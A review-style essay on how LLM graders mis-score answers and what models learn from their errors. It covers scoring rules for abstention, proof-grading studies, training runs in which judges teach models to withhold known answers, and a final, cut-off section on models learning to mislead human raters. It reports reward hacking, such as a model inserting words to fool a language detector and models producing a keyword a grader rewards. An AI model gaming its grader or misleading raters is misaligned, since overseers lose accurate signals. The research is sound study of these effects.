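Grading against an answer key can discourage honesty about uncertainty even without any bias against hedges. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing has the higher expected score even when p is 1%.

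Their remedy is to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and state this rule in the question. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so t is the confidence threshold above which answering is worthwhile. The table shows the effect for a model with 60% confidence.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold | Expected score at 60% confidence | Better choice |
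|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | Abstain |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten well-known benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers against a rubric that could still give an admission of ignorance less credit than a passable answer with invented facts.

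The scoring rule can determine whether a more careful system looks better. In a follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), four models answered 4,326 factual questions. Each model was also tested in a more careful version, which answered twice and abstained if it judged its answers inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, this reduced wrong answers from 28% to 9% and correct answers from 71% to 61%. The careful version therefore scored worse on accuracy, but better with a one-point penalty for errors (0.52 against 0.43). GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same reversal.

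Stating the penalty does not guarantee that a model will act on it correctly. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better never answering. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B, given no threshold, kept answering until its confidence fell to about 39%. When given a threshold, the model weighted its own confidence only about two-thirds as heavily as the threshold. Developers also have to avoid training a model to withhold answers it knows.

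This argument is about abstaining, which differs from hedging because a hedged response such as "I think it's Paris" still contains an answer. A grader that ignores the hedge gives it full credit if Paris is right. Right-or-wrong scoring therefore gives a model no reason to hedge, but it penalizes hedging only if the grader treats the hedge as an error, as some LLM judges do. The 2026 article acknowledges that its three categories (correct, wrong and abstaining) don't yet handle phrases such as "I would guess".

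### Hedging as evasion

A grader can have good reasons to mark down a hedged answer. A model that adds "I'm not sure" to every answer is never confidently wrong, but its readers can't tell which answers to check. On a settled question, the hedge also makes the answer seem less certain than it is. The order proposed in *One Bias After Another* allows for this, since it can rank a direct correct answer above a hedged one.

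A hedge can also be a sign of error. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models' answers were wrong 64.0% of the time when they contained an unprompted hedge and 40.2% of the time when they did not. A grader that can't check either of two different answers therefore has some reason to choose the one without a hedge.

That reason does not apply when the grader knows which answer is correct, or when both versions give the same wrong answer. It is also weak in general, because 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge. Penalizing hedges also does not prevent evasion. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favored vague answers, which can be noncommittal without expressing doubt.

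A fairer rule would penalize doubt only when it is unwarranted. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, does this for confidence stated as a number. If a model states confidence q, its penalty is (1 − q)² when it is right and q² when it is wrong. If its real chance of being right is p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so the expected penalty is smallest when q equals p. A model with a 95% chance of being right has an expected penalty of about 0.05 if it states 95% confidence and 0.25 if it states 50%. A model with a 50% chance of being right has an expected penalty of 0.25 if it states 50% and about 0.45 if it states 95%. The rule therefore discourages both understating and overstating confidence, but it works only if the grader can tell whether the answer is correct.

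## When the judge cannot verify the answer

On hard questions, a judge often can't tell whether an answer is correct. It then has to rely on other signs, such as whether the answer looks complete, uses a familiar method or sounds confident. It should therefore make more errors on harder questions. It may be too strict or too lenient, depending on what it assumes about answers it can't follow.

Much of the evidence comes from mathematical proofs. Experts can usually determine whether a proof is valid, and a judge can't grade one just by comparing the last line with an answer key.

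### Scores that drift towards the middle

A simple model shows what to expect. Suppose a judge scores proofs out of 7 by combining its own check of the proof with a guess based on how such proofs usually turn out:

score = w × check + (1 − w) × guess

The weight w is close to 1 when the judge can verify every step and close to 0 when the judge cannot follow the answer. Suppose also that the check is right on average, and that the guess is normally 4 points but rises to 5 when the presentation is polished.

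| Proof | Easy to check (w = 0.9) | Hard to check (w = 0.4) | Hard to check and polished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, worth 7 | 6.7 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| Flawed, worth 1 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

When the proofs are hard to check, the judge is too strict with the correct one, which loses 1.8 points, and too lenient with the flawed one, which gains 1.8. It still ranks the correct proof higher, but with a pass mark of 6 it would reject both. Polish also has more effect, adding 0.6 points to a proof that is hard to check and only 0.1 to one that is easy to check.

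*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) found the drift towards the middle. The researchers collected 145 problems from six mathematics competitions and had three AI models each write a proof for every problem. Experts with competition experience scored the 435 proofs from 0 to 7. The researchers then had o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, grade the proofs with and without a reference solution and a marking scheme, which lists the points for each step.

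On proofs worth 0 to 2 points, o3 without help gave 1.7 points more on average than o3 with help. On proofs worth 5 to 7 points, it gave 0.8 points less. The researchers also split the problems by the score of o3's own proof. Without help, o3 gave 1.4 points more than with help on problems where its own proof had scored 2 or less, and 0.9 points less where it had scored 5 or more.

The second comparison may not be direct evidence that judges misgrade what they can't solve, because the problems o3 couldn't solve were probably too hard for the other two models as well. Most proofs of those problems would then be bad, and o3 may have overrated them for that reason. The unaided judge was also still too strict on the problems it could solve. Evidently a judge can misgrade answers to problems it is able to solve, and Zheng and colleagues had already found GPT-4 doing this on an elementary question.

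*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering et al., 2025) examines the same limitation. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour et al., 2026) cites it as evidence that an LLM judge fails on problems it cannot solve.

A model may also overlook an error in its own answer for the same reason that it made the error. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) compares AI judges with human verdicts on competition proofs. In that comparison, o3 judged 83.1% of all test proofs correctly but only 76.9% of its own, and three of the four models did worst on their own proofs. Ma and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own proofs 1.42 points too high on average, even with a reference solution and marking scheme, but o3 scored its own 0.37 points too low. Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no preference for proofs from the judge's own model family once they controlled for the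 experts' scores.

### Grading university mathematics

Gonzalez and colleagues built QEDBench, a benchmark of 272 problems in ten subjects at the late undergraduate and early graduate level. Five AI models tried to solve each problem. The 48 human graders had at least taken PhD-level courses and graded problems in their own fields. Two graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements.

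The experts gave each proof one of six scores from 0 to 1. A complete proof scored 1, a proof with a small omission 0.9, and a proof with one isolated error 0.75. A score of 0.9 or more counted as a pass. The instructions required full credit for any complete proof, even if it took a different route from the reference solution.

Seven AI models then graded the same proofs, and the table shows results for three of them. The last column's figures for GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick are calculated from the other columns and the experts' pass rate of 67.7%.

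| Judge | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

All three were much more likely to pass a flawed proof than to fail a sound one. DeepSeek-V3 failed sound proofs most often of the seven judges, at a rate of about one in eight. Gonzalez and colleagues compare their results with *Beyond Consensus* (Jain et al., 2025), in which LLM judges recognized over 96% of correct solutions but rejected fewer than 25% of invalid ones.

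The false acceptances are less alarming than they look, because a "flawed" proof could be nearly right. For example, a proof that an expert scored 0.75 and the judge scored 0.9 counted as a false acceptance. GPT-5.2 Pro's average score was only 0.035 above the experts' average of 0.795. The judges are also no longer among the best models.

The judges had to return a score before writing any explanation, which could have made them careless. But in other runs, where they could also write an analysis, they often described serious errors and still gave a passing or overly generous score. In one case, GPT-5.2 Pro noted that a proposed function did not have the required property and still gave the proof 0.5. The experts gave 0 to submissions that contained only the problem and an error message, while GPT-5.2 Pro gave them 0.25 or 0.5 despite noting that they contained no proof.

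A judge can easily tell that an error message is not a correct answer, so when it gives the message half marks, some of the leniency must come from a tendency to avoid very low scores rather than a failure to spot the error. That tendency would raise the scores of easy and hard answers alike.

### Harsh in some subjects, generous in others

The judges' errors differed by subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max scored proofs 0.36 and 0.30 higher than the experts did. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored them 0.14 and 0.15 lower. In algorithms, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 scored them slightly lower, by 0.05 and 0.07.

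Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts in complex analysis accept shortcuts in standard calculations because every specialist knows the missing steps, while AI judges favor answers that write them out. If so, AI judges do penalize dense expert writing. This explanation is consistent with the earlier study of document analyses, in which AI judges responded favorably to stated assumptions that some specialists thought too obvious to include.

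However, a judge could produce much of this pattern without treating the subjects differently. Suppose it always passes 38% of flawed proofs and fails 9% of sound ones. It would then pass 54% of the proofs in a subject where 30% are sound, which looks very generous, and 86% in a subject where 90% are sound, which looks a little harsh.

The solvers' success did vary that much. In combinatorics, experts passed only 9.1% of the proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 27.3% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.5. In differential equations, they passed all of Claude's proofs, so a judge could not have wrongly accepted any of them. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the judges' errors across subjects, with sound and flawed proofs treated separately. Complex analysis also seems to have supplied few problems, since it accounts for only six of the 214 that the researchers classified by whether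 a solution was available online.

### Correcting a false question

A correct answer can be unexpected because the question is wrong. One QEDBench problem was to prove that two properties both hold exactly when a graph has only one minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all its points. The claim is false in one direction, and some solvers gave a counterexample.

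DeepSeek-V3 gave one of these answers 0.75. It judged the counterexample valid but deducted marks because the task was to prove the equivalence. Gemini 3 Pro gave 0.9, explaining that the expected answer was probably a proof, even though the solver's insight was "superior to the flawed problem statement".

DeepSeek-V3 penalized the solver for something it got right, but the scores were not necessarily too low, because DeepSeek-V3 also apparently missed a real error. It praised the solver for showing that the second property alone is equivalent to having a unique tree. When GPT-5 Pro made that claim, the human expert called it wrong and gave the whole answer 0.25.

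The judges' instructions may also have encouraged these deductions. The judges had to grade exclusively by the rubric, and a rubric written for a true statement may have no criterion for crediting a refutation. Because the judges explained their scores only after giving them, their stated reasons might not be the real ones.

The judges made a more serious mistake in the opposite direction when another problem asked for a proof of a false statement in abstract algebra. Nearly all of them gave 0.9 to solutions that claimed to prove it, and GPT-5.2 Pro called one solution "mathematically sound and well-structured". One solver's proof relied on a false claim about polynomials in two variables, which the expert identified as the major mistake. Gonzalez and colleagues quote two expert scores for this problem, 0 and 0.25. Assuming that the question's premise is true can lead a judge both to accept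 a false proof and to mark down a refutation.

### Polish on hard material

Ma and colleagues examined the 20 proofs on which help changed o3's score the most, by at least four points each. They found that 80% of these cases involved a sophisticated presentation with a fundamental logical error. Without help, o3 gave one proof for a Putnam problem 7 points and described it as essentially correct. With help, it found that a central inequality could fail and gave the proof 1 point.

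This is evidence that polish can hide errors, though it doesn't show how often. AI models wrote all the proofs, and most of their writing is probably polished, so polish might be nearly as common in the proofs where the scores agreed. The 80% describes disagreements between two versions of the same judge. It doesn't mean that o3 disagreed with experts in 80% of hard cases, or that 80% of judges' errors are false acceptances.

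Even with help and five combined runs, o3 sometimes gave too many points to flawed proofs that resembled the marking scheme or used advanced tools. In one proof, Gemini built an elaborate argument about paths but never checked that they didn't cross, which the argument required.

QEDBench offers a rough measure of how a proof's appearance affects its score. Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick tended to give higher scores to proofs with denser mathematical notation, with correlations of 0.169 and 0.157. These correlations account for less than 3% of the variation in scores, and proofs with more notation may also be better. For GPT-5.2 Pro, the correlation was −0.036, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the judges generally penalized technical-looking answers, the correlations should have been clearly negative.

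Human experts can also fall back on plausibility. One QEDBench problem asked for a symmetric diagram made of convex polygons, which is known to be impossible in many cases. Llama 4 Maverick praised a solver's supposed construction and gave it 0.9. A human expert gave Gemini 3.0 Pro 0.5 for an answer that cited the right research paper but did not explain its main idea. The expert said the answer "should not be considered a proof" but deserved points because the problem was so hard. For another answer, the expert admitted not having fully read the paper the solver was trying to explain.

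None of the three proof studies varied polish and difficulty separately, so the prediction that polish matters more when a proof is hard to check fits these examples but remains largely untested. A test would add the same polish to easy and hard proofs and compare how much their scores changed.

### Correct proofs that lose points

With five runs and full help, o3, the judge that Ma and colleagues recommend, scored 10.8% of the proofs more than a point higher than the experts did and 12.2% more than a point lower. It was therefore about as likely to be too strict as too lenient. Ma and colleagues read 50 of its worst-graded proofs and found three common reasons for low scores.

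- Some proofs began with a mistaken approach and then started again. Experts graded the final argument, while the judge also counted the abandoned one. DeepSeek-R1's proof for a 2023 problem began with incorrect equations and ended with a valid solution.
- The judge sometimes penalized one error twice, first by withholding points for the steps it affected and then by applying a general deduction.
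- Small slips could cost a lot. In one geometry proof that used coordinates, a mislabeled point led the judge to treat everything that depended on it as unjustified.

Only the first reason, a penalty for messy presentation, clearly applies to proofs that end up fully correct. It might also hurt an expert who writes "wait, that doesn't work" in the middle of a sound explanation. The third reason affects proofs in which every step depends on an earlier one. Geometry and algebra each accounted for about a quarter of the failures.

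None of these examples shows a judge rejecting a complete proof only because its method was unusual, and few studies have tested for this directly. Gonzalez and colleagues blame DeepSeek-V3's 12.3% false rejection rate on its failure to look beyond standard proof templates, but they do not report the rate separately for standard and unusual proofs. The rejected proofs might instead have been too brief or badly written.

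Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their human experts, too, may have given too little credit to valid non-standard proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues let the human judges for the Open Proof Corpus decline to grade proofs they found too complex or convoluted. This was sensible, but it could exclude the correct proofs that are hardest to follow. If an expert and an AI judge both reject a correct proof because they can't follow it, a study that relies on the expert will count the AI's verdict as right.

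Marking schemes can also disadvantage unusual methods. Ma and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write marking schemes from official solutions. Experts who reviewed early versions complained that partial credit typically followed the official steps. A solver who made real progress by another method could therefore earn less than one who had completed the first few official steps.

The researchers compared three sets of instructions for the judge. The flexible instructions required equivalent credit for valid alternative steps, the strict ones required the judge to follow the scheme literally and penalize deviations, and the basic ones gave little guidance on using the scheme. On average, o3's scores were 0.01 points below the experts' with the flexible instructions, 0.30 below with the strict ones and 0.17 above with the basic ones. Strict instructions helped o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro because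 both had been too generous. The comparison shows that an instruction meant to prevent leniency can make a strong judge too strict, although it does not isolate the effect on unusual proofs.

### What a reference changes

With a reference, a judge can compare an argument with something known to be right instead of having to check it on its own. How much this helps depends on the reference and on what the judge has to decide. The table shows how far five judges' average scores were above or below the experts' scores in the study by Ma and colleagues, in points out of 7.

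| Judge | No help | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.89 | +1.00 | +1.82 |

All five judges were too generous when they had neither a reference solution nor a marking scheme. A reference solution alone made only a modest difference for most of them. A marking scheme alone removed much of the excess generosity and made the two strongest judges slightly too strict. With both, all five were more generous than with the marking scheme alone.

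The marking scheme's large effect suggests that, without it, the judges may sometimes have found the errors but given more points for partial progress than a competition would. The comparison favors the marking scheme because the experts graded with the same one. When the researchers gave o3 newly generated schemes instead, its average error rose from 0.96 points to between 1.16 and 1.20, still well below its error of 1.68 without help.

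The generosity was easier to see in a set of mostly worthless proofs. The researchers had two small models attempt 36 of the problems, and about 70% of their proofs earned 0 points. Without help, GPT-4o's scores were off by 3.9 points on average. Since the average proof was worth less than one point, most of that error must have been overmarking. o3's scores for these proofs were off by 1.8 points without help and 0.5 with it.

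Dekoninck and colleagues found almost no benefit from giving model judges a reference solution. Human judges marked each of the 5,062 proofs in their corpus correct or incorrect. In a test on 292 proofs, GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict 89.3% of the time without a reference solution and 89.0% with one. With a reference solution, agreement fell by 2.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and rose by 2.8 points for o3. None of these changes was statistically significant.

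The different tasks may explain the disagreement, since a judge that only has to say whether a proof is correct doesn't have to assign credit for partial progress. Accuracy can also stay the same when a judge becomes stricter, for example if a reference makes it reject five more flawed proofs and five more sound ones. Dekoninck and colleagues report only overall accuracy for this experiment, so their result does not show whether reference solutions made the judges stricter.

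Their results also show that some models can verify hard material fairly well. Two human judges agreed on 90.4% of the proofs that both had graded, and GPT-5 agreed with human verdicts nearly as often. Weaker models did badly. GPT-4.1 was right on 61.4% of the test proofs, while a judge that rejected every proof would have been right on 64%, because only 36% of the proofs were correct.

### Answer keys

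When a problem has a short final answer, comparing it with a reference answer can almost completely replace verification. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested AI models on problems from the Korean university entrance exam, with data on how many students got each one wrong. To grade the responses, GPT-5 only had to check whether the final answer meant the same as the official one. Recognizing that ½ equals 0.5 is no harder when 95% of students failed the problem than when 20% did, so the judge's errors should depend much less on the problem's difficulty.

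The researchers used an LLM because exact text matching can reject a correct answer for its wording alone. A program that compares characters would reject ½ if the key contained 0.5, and correct answers in an unusual form are the most likely to be rejected this way. An LLM can avoid the simplest of these errors, but it may still fail on long formulas or on explanations that have no single correct wording. An answer key doesn't necessarily keep an LLM from rejecting answers for their style either, since GPT-4o rejected many hedged answers even when it was given the correct one.

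Grading against an answer key also doesn't test the solver's reasoning. Dekoninck and colleagues checked the proofs behind correct final answers and found that many were invalid. Requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Using a key can therefore prevent false rejections of unfamiliar reasoning but still let through bad reasoning that reaches the right answer.

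A judge without a reference answer could decline to give a verdict, but the judges in QEDBench did not have that option, and models do not use it reliably when they do. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about Korean fire-safety law that required two linked documents. When the researchers withheld one document and added an option for questions that could not be answered, GPT-4o chose that option 72.1% of the time and four other models chose it between 43.0% and 54.4% of the time. Further training on legal texts made two of those models better at answering with full information but worse at recognizing that information was missing. The models were answering questions rather than grading answers, but a judge without the necessary evidence faces much the same choice.

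### When strictness becomes the larger problem

In these proof studies, judges without a marking scheme usually gave flawed proofs more credit than the experts did, and weaker judges were more lenient still. A strong judge with a detailed scheme was too harsh about as often as it was too lenient, though strict instructions could make judges more likely to reject good proofs than to accept flawed ones.

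The number of errors of each kind also depends on what share of the proofs are sound. Of every 100 proofs in QEDBench, GPT-5.2 Pro passed about 12 that the experts failed and failed about 6 that the experts passed. If 90% of the proofs had been sound and its error rates on sound and flawed proofs had stayed the same, it would have passed about 4 flawed proofs and failed about 8 sound ones. The two kinds of error would be equally common if about 81% of the proofs were sound. The experts passed 86.4% of Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs, so a judge with these error rates would wrongly reject more of that model's proofs than it would wrongly accept.

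The judge's error rates might change as the solver improves, because a stronger solver's remaining mistakes are probably harder to find, so the judge would accept a larger share of them. But when most answers are correct, even a lenient judge can wrongly reject more answers than it wrongly accepts. If the correct answers it rejects are mainly unusual or dense, the judge will penalize difficulty, and this will not be visible in its generous average score.

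## What a trained model learns from a grader's mistakes

When developers train a model on a grader's scores, the grader's mistakes can change how the model answers questions the grader never saw. Training can turn a small bonus for typical answers into a strong preference for them. If the grader rejects correct answers, the model can learn to withhold correct answers it could give. It can also learn to make wrong answers more convincing if the grader accepts them. Both effects make the model less honest, even if nobody intended them.

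### A judge that rejected former capitals

Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, correctly named the capital of the Roman Empire in all 32 attempts. After 120 steps of training with an LLM judge, it said "I don't know" instead. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) traced this change to the judge's verdicts on twelve other answers.

They trained Llama and another small model, Qwen2.5 7B, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 point if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" scored 0.5. Answering therefore scored higher on average only if the grader would accept the answer more than half the time. The scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues has the same threshold when the penalty for a wrong answer is one point. Each run used 750 training questions and tested the model on about 750 others.

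The judge was a model of similar size, Qwen3.5 9B. It estimated the probability that an answer was correct from the question and the answer alone, without a reference answer. With a threshold of 50%, the judge accepted so many wrong answers that the models learned to answer nearly every question. Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold until the judge accepted about 35% of the untrained model's answers. For Llama, the resulting threshold was about 98%, so the judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, an answer it had rated 96% likely to be correct.

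In one dataset, 17 of the training questions asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. Yue and Vance then asked the trained model about former states that had not appeared in training, such as Yugoslavia and Austria-Hungary. It refused to name 98% of the 187 capitals it had named correctly before training, but only 1% of the 65 present-day capitals in the test. For example, it still named Astana as the capital of Kazakhstan.

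Part of this loss came from the grader's strictness alone. When the grader instead rejected correct answers at random, so that Llama abstained about as often overall, Llama refused to answer 54% of the questions about former-state capitals, compared with 2% when the grader was an ordinary answer key.

The trained model was also stricter about former states than its judge. The judge would have accepted 13% of Llama's correct answers about the former states in the test, but Llama refused to give 95% of those too. Another judge, built on OLMo 2, rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The model trained with it showed a wider gap, refusing 89% for former states and 5% for present-day ones.

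### Changing only the twelve verdicts

To test whether the twelve verdicts caused the refusals, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with fixed lists of verdicts copied from judges. One list came from a strict judge that accepted about 35% of answers, and the other from a more lenient judge that accepted as many answers as the answer key did. They then changed only the verdicts on the twelve correct answers about former states. The table shows how many of the former-state capitals in the test each model refused.

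| Correct training answers rejected, out of 12 | Llama, strict list | Qwen, strict list | Llama, lenient list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% | 5% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% | not tested |
| 8 | 91% | 81% | not tested |
| 12 | 97% | 76% | 90% |

The result is clearest with the lenient list, where changing twelve of the 750 verdicts from accept to reject raised refusals from 5% to 90%. All three runs with those twelve answers rejected had far more refusals than any of the three with them accepted. The strict list rejected many other answers, so Llama refused some questions about former-state capitals even when the grader accepted all twelve. Its refusal rate in that condition was 9% in one run and 54% in the other.

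The scoring rule explains much of the effect. If the grader rejects eleven of twelve correct answers, answering those questions earns an average of 0.08 points, while abstaining earns 0.5. If it rejects only four, the average is 0.67, which should still favor answering. But including the five former-state questions that Llama did not answer correctly lowers that average to about 0.47 over all 17 questions, slightly less than abstaining earns. This arithmetic is only a rough guide, because Yue and Vance found that a rule based on expected reward did not explain the differences between judges.

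### Withheld answers and unchanged averages

Training had mostly changed whether the model answered, and it could still produce most of the answers it refused to give. Yue and Vance blocked the first word of any refusal and let the model continue, repeating this up to five times. With "I don't know" blocked, Llama named the right capital for 94% of the former states it had refused to answer about.

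For a user, it is a failure of honesty when a model says "I don't know" to a question it can answer. This doesn't show that the model is deliberately hiding its knowledge, because a model that had only learned to give a certain reply to a certain kind of question would behave the same way.

Blocking refusals is not a general remedy, because it would also bring back wrong answers that the training was meant to prevent. When models trained with the strict Qwen judge were forced to answer all the new questions they had refused, they were right only about 35% of the time, so many of the refusals were appropriate.

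Sometimes training made the model less able to answer correctly. On one dataset, the grader matched text against short reference answers and rejected 37% to 39% of the answers that a more careful check counted as right. In four of six runs with this grader, Qwen ended up answering "I don't know" to every question. When forced to answer, it was right on 4% of new questions, compared with 26% before training. The false rejections were spread over all kinds of questions, and the model learned to refuse in general.

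The loss of a single category of answers is harder to notice. Models trained with strict judges withheld 25.5 answers they knew per 100 new questions, while models trained with random rejections withheld 26.6 when they abstained equally often. The strict judges changed which answers the models withheld but had little effect on how many.

Even a developer who compared average scores could miss the problem. Making the Qwen judge as strict as the answer key cut Llama's wrong answers to a third but left its average score almost unchanged, at 81 out of 100 instead of 82. Llama declined to answer 42% of the questions about capitals of former states that it had known, compared with 26% of questions overall. In the experiment with the lenient list, rejecting the twelve answers lowered the average score by 2.6 points, but a developer would not have known which answers caused the drop.

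A jury did not prevent the loss either. Yue and Vance trained the models on the majority verdict of five judges from different developers, which again accepted about 35% of answers. The jury distinguished right from wrong answers better than its members did, but it still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers, and the trained models refused 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the questions about former-state capitals. The judges tended to reject the same correct answers, so a vote could not cancel their errors.

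Categories other than former states were also affected. On new questions about which country something was in, Llama models trained with strict judges refused to answer 83% of those that the untrained model had answered correctly and with almost no variation. Models trained with equally strict random rejections refused 42%, and those trained with the answer key refused 3%.

### Why patterns generalize and single errors do not

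A judge's false acceptances had a much narrower effect. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model often memorized it for that question, but a wrong answer to one question rarely helps on another. Yue and Vance measured how much of the effect of each kind of error carried over from the training questions to new ones.

| Grader's error | Share of the effect that appeared on new questions |
|---|---|
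| Accepts an arbitrary set of wrong answers | 1% |
| Rejects correct answers on a random half of each kind of question | 4% |
| Accepts wrong answers that other judges reject | 9% |
| Accepts most wrong answers of five or more words | 67% |
| Rejects most correct answers to eight kinds of question | 77% to 87% |

In the first row, a formula that scrambles the text of the question and answer determined which wrong answers earned a point, so the model had no pattern to learn. After training, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of the model's wrong answers on the training questions. On new questions it accepted 35% to 36%, the rate expected by chance.

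The model answers new questions without the grader, so it can only apply what it can recognize in the question or in its own answer. For example, it can recognize that a question asks for the capital of a former state, but not that a grader would have accepted a particular false answer.

The table also shows that errors generalize when they follow a pattern the model can use, not simply because they are rejections. Yue and Vance expected false rejections to carry over more than false acceptances because false rejections are easier to predict from the question, but a direct test did not support this. Rejections on a random half of each kind of question had little effect elsewhere, while rewards for long wrong answers carried over strongly.

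Many biases in reward models are patterns of this sort. A model can pad any answer or remove the hedge from any sentence, so if a grader rewards these habits, the model is likely to use them on new questions too. Yue and Vance tested this only for changes to the form of short answers, such as their length, but in all eight runs that rewarded long answers, the model also gave long answers to new questions.

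A grader's correct knowledge did not generalize much either. On new questions, models trained with an answer key, a much stronger judge, or a judge that saw reference answers corrected only about one more answer per hundred than models trained with none of these.

### Training on the model's own vote

Since so little of a grader's knowledge carried over, Yue and Vance tried a grader with no knowledge. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each training question from the model. If at least 20 matched, they used that answer as the key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned points.

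Across six combinations of model and dataset, this method scored on average 0.2 points out of 100 lower than training with the answer key (95% interval from 1.1 points lower to 0.7 higher). The trained models refused to name 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama) of the former-state capitals they had known, compared with 82% and 98% after training with the strict Qwen judge.

The method relies on agreement among the model's samples as a reasonable sign that an answer is right. For Qwen on one trivia dataset, about 29 of the 32 samples had to agree before an answer was right even half the time. With a cutoff of 20, training rewarded many confident errors, and the trained model scored 3.4 points below the one trained with the answer key. Raising the cutoff to 27 removed the difference. Developers therefore need some questions with known answers to choose the cutoff, though not for the training itself.

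A cutoff that is too strict brings the original problem back. When all 32 samples had to agree, the trained Qwen model refused 24% of the questions about former-state capitals, and the trained Llama model refused 59%. A model may also answer a hard question correctly only occasionally, and training on its own vote would then teach it to abstain or to repeat a more common mistake. Better graders still outperformed the model's own vote. The much stronger judge scored 2.0 points higher on average, and the judge with reference answers scored 3.1 points higher. The models trained with these judges refused none of the capital questions.

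### From unfamiliar topics to difficult answers

The judges were stricter about unfamiliar topics, but an answer like "Rome" is not difficult in wording or length. Nobody has tested whether a judge that rejects dense or technical explanations would make a model refuse the questions that need them. The models were small, the answers were a few words long, and each result comes from only a few runs. Yue and Vance wanted to test for a similar effect in open-ended requests but could not, because the judges' rejections there were not concentrated in particular categories.

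Some evidence suggests that graders wrongly reject correct answers mainly on hard questions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a test of a judge that had no reference answers. The judge rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

Under the scoring rule of Yue and Vance, rejections at that rate could make abstaining worthwhile. Suppose a model gets 90% of the hardest problems right and the judge accepts 51% of its correct answers. The model then earns an average of about 0.46 points per problem from correct answers, less than the 0.5 it would get for saying "I don't know". Any wrong answers that the judge accepts would raise that average and could make answering the better choice. The model would also have to recognize from the question that a problem is hard.

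A model may respond differently if the grader penalizes its wording. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add decimal numbers, with no reward for abstaining. One of their graders rejected correct answers that used a common formatting command. Models trained with this grader learned to avoid the command and eventually did nearly as well as those trained with a perfect grader.

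The same study included a grader that rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while an OLMo model inserted repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both could then earn rewards for correct sums, so the false rejections only delayed learning.

These experiments suggest that the effect of a penalty on difficult answers depends on whether the model can easily avoid it. If a grader rejects technical wording, the model can put the same answer in plainer words, though it may lose some precision. Rewording won't help when the grader rejects correct answers about a whole subject. The model would then learn to abstain if abstaining is rewarded. Otherwise, Egashira and colleagues point out, it would get no useful signal about that subject.

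### Wrong answers that convince people

In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, accepting wrong answers did more lasting damage than rejecting correct ones. When a grader accepted any answer containing a certain word, the models learned to produce that word and stopped improving or got worse. Human raters are harder to exploit than a keyword check, but they also accept wrong answers that look right.

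*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), an influential early test, trained two 7-billion-parameter models that are now long out of date. One answered two-choice questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers. The other wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems.

People then judged whether answers from before and after training were correct. For the reading task, 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

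The reading model was trained with one of two reward models, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. The programming model earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because the students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. The table shows how training changed the raters' approval of the answers, and how often they accepted wrong ones.

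| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
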